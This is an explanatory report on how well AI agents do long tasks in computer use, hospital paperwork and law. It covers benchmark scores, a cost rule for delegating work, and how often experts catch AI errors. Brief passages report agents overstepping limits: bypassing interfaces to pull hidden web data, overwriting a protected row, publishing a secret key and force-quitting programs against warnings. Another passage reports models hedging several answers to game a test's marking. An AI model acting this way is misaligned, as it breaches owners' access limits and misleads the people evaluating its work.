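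Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface. Office automation was next at about 9%, and medicine and law were each around 1%. People have therefore gained far more experience supervising agents in software than in medicine or law. Software is also easy to test, and a bad change is usually easy to undo.

By mid-October, at their peak on an average day, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% were running at least sixteen.

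The longest well-known project is the July 2026 rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. The whole project took AI agents 11 days of elapsed time, and one engineer guided the work throughout. The agents could check the existing code whenever it was unclear what a piece of the new program should do, and they could compare the two versions' behaviour to find mistakes.

According to emptysqua.re, the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a test oracle, a reliable way to tell whether the result is right. An existing program comes close to being an oracle for its own rewrite, as with Bun. Moving a law firm's old leases to a new template is similar, because the old lease shows what the new one must contain. Working out why a patient is losing weight has no comparable reference to check the answer against.

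## Why do computer-use agents lag behind coding agents?

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, while coding agents work through files and commands. Computer-use agents lag behind mainly because working through a screen takes more steps, rarely shows whether the result is right, and often leaves no way to undo a mistake. When *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested them on desktop tasks that take a person about 1.6 hours, the best agent fully completed only 20.6%. By late October the top score on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard was 44%, though another run of the same model reached 31%. The best coding agents had an even chance of completing software tasks many times longer.

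### One change, made two ways

Suppose a clinic wants a computer-use agent to change a patient's phone number. The agent starts with a screenshot. The model finds the search box in the picture and replies with an instruction to click 412 pixels from the left edge and 96 from the top. The scaffold moves the mouse there, clicks, waits for the program to respond and takes a new screenshot. The agent needs several more of these cycles to type the name, pick the right patient from a list, open the contact page, replace the number and save it.

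A coding agent with access to the same records can write one command that finds the patient by number and changes the phone field. It gets back a line of text confirming that one record changed. A second command can compare the record with the request and print "pass" or "fail".

Some computer-use agents also receive the accessibility tree, a text list of on-screen buttons and fields that screen readers for blind people use. The model can then name the button to click instead of estimating its position, but it still has to work through the same pages.

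### Hitting the right spot

Clicking accurately was once the obvious problem for computer-use agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cites a finding from the original OSWorld test that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failed examples. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, a smartphone agent that could pick the correct button but fail because it tapped slightly beside it.

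Models have become much better at locating items on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this with screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that misses its target can usually see that nothing happened and click again. *OSWorld 2.0* found that by 2026 agents handled individual clicks well and failed for other reasons.

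Inaccurate clicking probably never explained the whole gap between computer-use agents and coding agents. METR noted that agents did about as badly on WebArena, which tests them on websites and gives them the structure of each page as text.

### Hundreds of steps on a screen that moves

In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, lowering the limit from 300 steps to 150 reduced the share of tasks Opus 4.7 fully completed from 13% to 4.6%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13% at either limit. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct requests to programs and file operations, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and using the screen. GPT-5.5 could also send several actions at once, which Opus 4.7 could not do in these runs, so avoiding the screen explains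 only part of the difference.

Each step also takes time. The testers paused for three seconds after every action so that the screen could catch up, which adds 16 minutes to a 318-step task, on top of the time the model takes to think. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is well under the 1.6 hours a person typically needs on the full set, so slowness is becoming less of a problem.

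The screen can also change while the agent is thinking. In one task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. The agent sees the close button but clicks where it used to be. People close such pop-ups easily. In another task, a chat message changes the approval rules while the agent is processing purchases, and agents often kept applying the old rules. A coding agent usually works on files that stay the same until it changes them.

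### No test to run and no way back

A coding agent can often learn that its work is wrong by running a test. On most screens, the closest thing to a test is a message confirming that a form was submitted, which appears even if the form contains mistakes. In an expenses task, an agent read the rules, matched bank charges to receipts and submitted the claim, but the claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents.

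Agents also look for mistakes less than they could. In OSWorld 2.0, they spent 9.8% of their activity on checking, and every model spent less than 7% of its effort detecting and repairing errors. They therefore have room to improve without clicking more accurately or running for longer.

A bad change to code is usually easy to undo, but nobody can unsend an email, and withdrawing a form from a government office may take weeks. In a J-1 student visa application task, weaker agents submitted the form without the required financial evidence instead of asking the user for it.

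Other side effects in OSWorld 2.0 were less visible. One agent published a project that contained a secret access key. Another had 398 MB of free disk space, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. A third repeatedly force-quit a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. A coding agent could just as easily publish a secret key, so the difference between computer-use and coding agents is one of degree.

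Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI reports that on its internal computer-use safety test, GPT-6 Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so these aren't rates for everyday use. A company's own test is also weak evidence about its rivals' models.

### Few tasks that a program can mark

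Reinforcement learning depends on checkable tasks. These are easy to find in software, because programmers already write tests for their code, but desktop work has no comparable source of them. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the computer-use test OSWorld, checked the test in four rounds before releasing it in April 2024, then spent hundreds of hours maintaining it. Outside institutions still reported about 300 problems. The group concluded that reliable automatic marking takes far more human work than it had expected.

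OSWorld 2.0 took at least as much work to build. A small team of trained annotators made about 90% of the tasks, and two people then worked through each one to check that it was solvable and graded fairly. The team also asked a language model to propose tasks, but these tended to have unrealistic files and string together unrelated operations.

The best evidence that the shortage matters comes from a study of hospital paperwork. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on just 100 tasks with checkable results. Its success rate on new tasks rose by 23 percentage points, and it beat the best commercial agent by 14%. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the simulated websites, which were the same in training and testing. Such familiarity would still be useful to a hospital, whose staff use the same few systems every day.

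### OSWorld, from 12% to 86%

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document. At its launch in 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of them and people about 72%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen, and the best system of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results.

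These scores suggest that agents have overtaken people, but the makers corrected many of the tasks in July 2025, so the 72% and the 86% come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task and identified several other problems:

- Agents can do about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typing commands, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with commands and short programs.
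- About 10% have serious errors, such as a wrong answer key.
- About 10% depend on live websites, which may change or disappear.
- Many have ambiguous instructions, so part of the score measures how well an agent guesses what the author meant.

One task is to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet shown at 260%. The marking program accepts any smaller size, even an unreadable 10%. In another, "align the first textbox" could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough.

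The tasks are also short. The median task has six actions and takes a person about two minutes. A high score therefore shows that an agent can do simple jobs in common programs, some of them without using the screen much. It doesn't show whether the agent can carry information across several programs for an hour or more.

### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are different measurements

XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 to test exactly that. It has 108 tasks, many of which spread the information the agent needs across emails, files, bank records and simulated websites. The marking program checks an average of 27 points per task. Epoch AI distinguishes two scores based on these checks:

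- The full-completion score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every check.
- The partial score is the average share of checks passed.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks with 25 equally weighted checks each. It passes 25 checks on the first task, 24 on the second and 5 on the third. Its partial score is (100% + 96% + 20%) / 3 = 72%, but its full-completion score is 33%.

Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% in June is a full-completion score, while the 72.6% OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra in September is a partial score. OpenAI gave no full-completion figure in its announcement. The 72.6% also comes from a revised version of the test and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. The table below shows both scores.

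| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks | – | 72.6% |

The choice of scoring method affects results much more than the choice of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a partial score of 62.7% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 65.7% on the offline tasks, a gap of three points. Its full-completion score on the leaderboard was 35 points lower than its partial score there.

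Systems with partial scores of about 69% to 73% fully completed between 28% and 39% of tasks. If GPT-6 Astra is similar, it fully completes about a third. There is a similar gap on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks in real software. OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, while Snorkel AI lists a pass rate of 34.2%, probably because OpenAI's figure includes partial credit.

The newer full-completion scores are uncertain too. Snorkel AI's table lists two Claude Opus 5 runs with results 13 points apart and doesn't explain the gap, though both used the model's highest reasoning setting and sent actions in batches. The table gives Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 39.3%, but Steel.dev, a software vendor that tracks published scores, lists 32.0% from Meta, the model's maker. Steel.dev warns that releases of the test differ in tasks and marking. It also lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, from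 a run in which Anthropic modified the tasks. A cautious estimate is that the best agents now fully complete 30% to 45% of these tasks, up from about 20% in June.

The two scores together also show that when Opus 5 reached 44.3%, it passed about 60% of the checks on the average task it did not finish. Someone would have to find the failed 40% before using the result.

### METR's comparison, a year later

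In July 2025, METR used published test scores to estimate time horizons for several kinds of work. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is roughly how long a 50-fold increase takes at one doubling every four months.

METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. It used the average from its software tests, a steepness of 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is a β of about 0.87 in the formula from the first section. It called the result highly uncertain. It also had no other test of agents working from screenshots. The same assumption gives a rough figure for OSWorld 2.0. If we treat every task as 1.6 hours long, METR's formula gives:

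h = 96 minutes × (p / (1 − p))^(1/0.87)

For Claude Opus 4.8, p is 0.206 and the 50% horizon for computer use is about 20 minutes. METR's software horizon for the slightly older Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, about 36 times as long. Claude Opus 5 has a computer-use horizon of 39 or 74 minutes, depending on the run. GPT-6 Astra's software horizon of a working week is about 62 or 32 times as long, though the two models come from different companies. By this measure the gap is somewhat narrower than METR found in 2025, but the estimates are too rough to establish that it has shrunk. Horizons for both computer use and software have grown many times over.

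The lag may also have narrowed when measured in time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a software horizon of about an hour in early 2025. If the higher Opus 5 run is right, computer-use agents had passed that length within about a year and a half, rather than two years.

These estimates probably overstate how well agents do on short tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take under 45 minutes, and none of those over 163 minutes. On 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, agents passed less than 30% of the checks on average. Some of these tasks involve a moving pop-up or checking an edited video by eye. How long a task takes a person is therefore a worse guide to its difficulty for agents in computer use than in software, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

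### Hospital and legal paperwork

*HealthAdminBench* tests agents on administrative work that hospital staff do every day. Bedi and colleagues spent over 100 hours watching them, then built simulated versions of a patient record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. There are 135 tasks:

- 60 on prior authorization, an insurer's approval before a treatment
- 60 on insurance claims that the insurer has refused
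- 15 on orders for medical equipment

In a hard task, the agent might have to find the diagnosis in the record, fill in the insurer's form, attach the right notes and write the outcome back into the record. If an equipment order has an invalid document, the agent has to stop.

The average task has between 12 and 13 parts, and the agent must get them all right, because one omission can invalidate a submission. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks (36.3%), while GPT-5.4 got the most individual parts right (82.8%). Agents typically made errors in handling documents and copying data from one system to another.

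The work would probably be harder in a real hospital. The simulation leaves out login codes, expired sessions and the puzzles websites use to block bots. Some agents were also given stable labels for every button, which real record systems and insurers' sites typically don't expose. But both models date from early 2026, and full-completion scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen considerably since.

The tasks in these tests closest to legal office work are the forms in OSWorld 2.0, which include visa applications and insurance claims. Snorkel AI also runs SnorkelLegal, which covers legal workflows that depend on evidence, procedure and authority. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score, passing 46.0% of tasks in a single run. Snorkel AI classes SnorkelLegal as a test of business environments, not computer use, so the score is a poor guide to how well an agent would use a court's filing website.

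### Do direct connections make the gap matter less?

Many programs have an application programming interface (API), which lets other software read and change their data. An agent that uses one can skip the screenshots, the clicks and most of the waiting. Epoch AI found that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on OSWorld than agents limited to the screen. Researchers have since built tests and scaffolds that combine screen control with other tools. OSWorld-MCP (2025) added direct connections to OSWorld's programs, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives an agent both a mouse and a command line on the OSWorld 2.0 desktop.

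Working through code avoids some failures but doesn't lead to many more completed tasks. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5, which worked mostly through code, scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of tasks, and Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% when it took one action at a time. These figures come from one run per model, and the models differ in other ways.

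The direct route isn't always better. In the purchase-approval task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible program and kept the row intact, but missed one of the approvals. A direct connection speeds up wrong entries as well as right ones, and it doesn't help an agent notice that a rule has changed.

An agent may also lack permission to take the shortcut. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, sometimes by pulling hidden data out of a web page. An official API lets the software's owner limit what an agent can read and change, but an improvised shortcut can ignore those limits.

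Direct connections will therefore help most when an organisation controls the software its agents use. Hospitals already have a standard for exchanging patient records, called FHIR, and Bedi and colleagues describe an earlier test, MedAgentBench, in which agents use it to do clinical tasks. But they report that much administrative work runs through old systems with no API. A hospital can add a connection to its own record system but not to an insurer's website, and staff still send documents by fax.

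## How reliable must an agent be before handing it work makes sense?

How reliable an agent must be depends mostly on what an uncaught mistake costs and what share of mistakes a check catches. In the invented example below, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is worth using if an uncaught mistake costs about ten times as much as the job. If a mistake costs a hundred times as much, the agent must succeed about 94% of the time with a good check and 99% of the time without one. In most experiments so far, experts caught far fewer mistakes than this example assumes.

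### A cost rule for one job

Handing a job to an agent pays when

run cost + checking cost + (1 − p) × [d × cost of redoing + (1 − d) × loss from an uncaught error] < cost of a human doing it

p is the agent's success rate on this kind of job, and d is the share of its failures that the check catches. The term in square brackets is the average cost of a failure. If the check catches the failure, a person redoes the job; otherwise the faulty work reaches the client or patient and causes the loss.

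Suppose a person would do the job for 900, the run costs 20, the check costs 200 and catches nine failures in ten, and an uncaught error loses 10,000. All these numbers are invented. The average failure then costs 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,810, and handing over costs:

- at p = 0.8: 20 + 200 + 0.2 × 1,810 = 582, which is less than 900
- at p = 0.5: 20 + 200 + 0.5 × 1,810 = 1,125, which is more

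The two options cost the same when the agent's success rate, p, is about 62%. If an uncaught error costs 100,000, the average failure costs 10,810, and p must exceed about 94% for delegation to be cheaper. Without any check, delegation costs 20 + (1 − p) × 100,000, so p must exceed about 99%. METR's curves suggest that even strong agents reach that level only on software tasks of a few minutes.

The table gives the success rate the agent needs for different checks, each costing 200 except in the first row.

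| Failures the check catches | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 91.2% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| 65% | 83.4% | 98.1% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 31.4% | 64.0% |

A check that catches 99 failures in 100 makes a mediocre agent useful even when the stakes are high, but one that catches only three in ten is barely worth paying for. The cost of redoing the work matters much less. If a person could repair a failed job for 300 instead of redoing it for 900, the required reliability would fall only from 93.7% to 93.4%.

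The rule also assumes that the firm knows p for this kind of job. A time horizon isn't enough to determine p, because success rates vary so much between types of work. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than 94% of the time, a firm would need to see it complete 49 typical jobs in a row correctly, with each one checked thoroughly.

### Why longer tasks cost more to check

A longer job usually leaves more to check, because it involves more sources and decisions, and later parts depend on earlier ones. If the agent passes parts of the work to other agents, whoever assigned the job has to verify both the agent's own work and that it properly verified the other agents' work, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) explains.

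Some errors can't be found by reading the agent's work. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the agent missed. A lawyer can look up a citation, but nothing in the document points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find it. If a check has to cover such omissions, it costs about as much as doing the job, so handing the job over can't save money.

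Suppose that checking an agent's work takes 27% of the time a person would need to do the job, and that the check catches every error. If an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours gets a two-hour job, a person still has to do the job half the time, so the average saving is 23%. The saving is the same for an agent with a 40-hour horizon that gets a 40-hour job. The longer horizon helps more with two-hour jobs. If success falls with job length as steeply as METR found on average in software, the agent with the 40-hour horizon completes about 93% of them, and the saving rises to 66%. Checking then makes up four fifths of the remaining time, and even a perfect agent could save no more than 73%.

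This argument holds only if checking time grows in proportion to the job. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, the business professor Ethan Mollick gives a different example, where checking takes half an hour. He advises giving the AI a one-hour task only if it is very likely to succeed, but thinks a ten-hour task could justify several hours of working with it. If checking the ten-hour task still took half an hour, handing it over would save time on average at a success rate of just over 5%. Such a short check is realistic for software with a good set of tests, but much less so for a legal opinion that depends on thirty documents.

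### What is left of the time saved

The 27% comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own jobs in 44 occupations. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, the professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and reviewing the model's work took 109.

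Their calculation is the cost rule with a perfect check. An expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

| Model | Win rate against the expert | Speed-up ignoring review | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
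| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but using it made them only 12% faster, and using GPT-4o slowed them down. GPT-5 cut the cost of the work by a factor of 1.18, saving about $55 on a $361 task. Running the model cost less than a dollar.

The win rate is a strict measure of success, because work that loses to an expert's can still be useful. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing entries acceptable but weaker, and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times.

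On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all its work. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average loss of $30,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $55 saving. The calculation also leaves out the time spent writing instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

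Newer models win more often. A page on the software company Valence's website puts the best model's rate of wins and ties at 72%, up from 48%, though it dates the result to before GDPval existed. With GPT-5's working time and the same review time, a 72% rate gives a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Win rates also fall steadily as tasks get longer, so the gains are larger than average on short tasks and smaller on long ones.

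### When output grows faster than checking

One software company shows what can happen when nobody has time for all the checks. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month.

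The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author.

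The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and staff may have let AI write the safer changes. The result is most relevant to work in which mistakes are easy to undo. Under the cost rule, skipping the check can be justified when an uncaught error causes only a small loss.

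The person who decides whether to check may also not bear the full loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI and check it, or hand it over unchecked. In the model, a tiny difference in someone's ability to check can change which option is best. Suppose that in the earlier invented job, with p = 0.8, an uncaught error costs the firm 10,000 but the employee only 1,000. Handing the job over then costs the employee 402 with a check and 220 without one, so it is rational to skip the check, even for an employee who is neither careless nor too trusting of the AI. The firm's cost is then 20 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,020, more than twice the cost of doing the job by hand.

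### How many wrong answers do experts catch?

The best evidence comes from medicine, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The table above shows that a check this weak is worth almost nothing.

Lung pathologists did far better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those, or one in ten, a pathologist adopted the error and worsened the diagnosis.

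Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 64.6% of cases. They did so in 92% of cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 34.8% where at least one did. The last figure is based on 23 decisions and could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The difference still suggests that adding citations to an agent's work can make its errors harder to catch.

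Those physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them better at checking it. A checker who wanted to do the same on a long task would have to do the whole task first.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them saw ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half saw it without those errors. Participants could ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The group shown the errors scored 14 points lower on diagnosis than the other group. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, it was about 28 points on those cases.

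Experience helps people somewhat in catching an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these results are close to a worst case.

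In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice they accepted must be higher. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent.

A warning can help physicians who use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a study of 72 physicians, those who saw a traffic-light rating with each piece of advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The researchers derived the ratings from three other models.

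No comparable figure exists for lawyers. Williams finds that studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, but not how likely lawyers are to notice. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations that the filers had missed. This count doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing. Courts can miss them too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a case in which both the lawyer and the trial court missed invented precedents, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

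### Can another AI do the checking?

AI checkers are cheap, and some catch more errors than the physicians above. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right, so a person would still have to check many sound citations.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms.

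This limits how much extra checking can achieve. In the invented example with a loss of 100,000, suppose a second check, also costing 200, catches nine in ten of the failures that the first one misses. The two checks together catch 99% of failures, and the success rate the agent needs falls from 94% to 75%. But if 7% of failures are omissions that neither check can find, the agent still needs a 94% success rate even with the second check.

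### People make mistakes too

The rule assumes the human makes no errors, which biases the comparison against the agent. If a person makes an uncaught error in 2% of jobs and each error costs 100,000, the human option costs 900 + 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,900. If the same risk applies whenever a person redoes a job the agent failed, the agent needs a success rate of about 79%, not 94%. If a colleague checks the person's work as thoroughly as the agent's, the agent needs about 90%.

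Human error rates can be high in routine legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, usually a ruling against somebody who didn't respond to the claim. In 4% of the cases, defects should have prevented any judgment, and 32% contained errors that needed amending before judgment. An agent that wrongly approved 3% of such cases would have done slightly better than the court on the most serious defects, though its error rate would look alarming against a standard of zero errors.

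The right comparison for an agent is with the people who would otherwise do the job, under their usual time pressure and with their usual checks. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the right comparison may be with no help at all.

A person checking an AI's work does not necessarily do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomized trials in which physicians working with a model did not automatically outperform the model by itself. A checker can reject good work as well as catch bad work, and the cost rule does not account for those wrongful rejections.

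### One mistake, a thousand times

An agent can pose more risk than people who have the same average error rate. Suppose a firm has 1,000 similar leases to review. If people misread 2% of them independently, about 20 reviews will be wrong, and the number will rarely be below 11 or above 29. Now suppose an agent has a 2% chance of misunderstanding how these leases state the renewal date, in which case it gets all 1,000 wrong, and otherwise gets them all right. The average is still 20 errors, but a firm that can survive 20 unhappy clients might not survive 1,000, so multiplying the loss from one error by the average number of errors understates the agent's risk.

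Repeated errors are easier to find than scattered ones if somebody checks carefully. Carefully comparing one lease with the agent's summary would expose its misunderstanding of the renewal clause, whereas checking 50 of the leases reviewed by people would find about one of their 20 mistakes. But if the agent's reading of the clause is plausible enough to fool a reviewer once, it will probably fool the same reviewer on every lease.

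Different AI systems may also share blind spots. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, versus 3.4% for human pairs. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so this overlap is evidence of similar judgment, not of shared mistakes. It is still a reason not to treat a second model's approval as an independent check.

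## How well do AI agents do whole legal tasks?

The best AI agents fully complete between a quarter and three quarters of the legal tasks in current tests, depending mainly on how many requirements each task has. In autumn 2026, they met every requirement on 73% of corporate law tasks with about four requirements each, 54% of research questions with about nine, and 27% of longer assignments that typically have several dozen. Even when agents failed a task, they usually met most of its requirements. But a lawyer can't send out work that omits something important, and often can't tell what is missing without redoing much of the work.

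### What several hours of legal work consist of

Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes a typical long assignment. A law firm partner advising on a fictional $458 million acquisition wants to know which of the target company's contracts have change-of-control provisions. These clauses give the other party rights, such as the right to end the contract, if the company is sold. The agent gets the data room, a folder of documents a buyer examines before a deal. The folder holds eight important contracts and other files that may or may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred pay plan. The agent has to find the provisions, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

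A junior lawyer would read the file, research the law, work out what each clause means for this deal, draft the memo and check every reference. A program can check parts of each step, but not the parts that matter most:

| Step | What a program can check | What a lawyer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Whether the agent opened every document | Whether it noticed every relevant clause |
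| Research | Whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the case supports the point, and whether a more important one is missing |
| Analysis | Sums, dates and deadlines | Whether the clause applies to this deal |
| Drafting | Cross-references, defined terms and required sections | Whether the advice is sound |

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, asked 92 lawyers how they spend their time. The lawyers spent half of it on core legal work, and 56% of that half on research, written reports and contracts. The tests below therefore cover the kind of work that takes up a little over a quarter of a lawyer's time. Much of the rest goes on meetings, messages, administration and dealing with clients.

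### Short answers from a large file

APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI systems. Teams of lawyers, bankers and consultants spent 5 to 10 days acting out a project, producing realistic emails, messages and documents. Legal projects average 161 files. The agent then does other tasks based on those files. It can use nine programs, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a PDF reader, but not the web.

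The original version had 160 corporate law tasks with an average of 4.6 criteria each. In one, the agent has to use a summary of claims, a survey of the ship and the US Oil Pollution Act to calculate the maximum liability of two companies after a shipping accident. The three criteria are the exact figure for each company and the conclusion that the two are equal. An agent that gets either figure wrong fails the task, even if its reasoning is good.

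In January 2026, the best agent on the law tasks, Gemini 3 Flash, fully completed 25.9% of them. In February, a model from Applied Compute reached 26.6%, with a partial score of 54.8%, according to Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026). By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 73.4%, with a partial score of 88.9%, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*.

Some of this rise comes from changes to the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mercor discovered in July that models were giving several answers to questions that had only one. The marking program looked only for the right answer, so hedging raised their scores. Version 1.1, released in September, gives hedged answers no credit, which lowered the scores of some older models by more than 20%. It also has clearer tasks, which raised scores overall. It is unclear which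 version Mercor used for its October page on corporate law, because the page mentions 160 tasks and version 1.1 has only 80 per profession.

### Legal research

Research is the largest part of lawyers' core work. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), produced for the evaluation company Vals AI, tests it separately. Fifteen practising US attorneys wrote 413 questions about invented situations, each with a model answer and an average of nine criteria. In one question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers. Both break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm. Agents can search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its citations are correct.

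Of 13 models released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of answers fully correct and a partial score of 85.4%. The weakest, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 12.6% and 68.0%. In November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reported a full-completion score of 53.8% for Astra for Law, which is GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal research. Less than two months earlier, it had scored about 46%.

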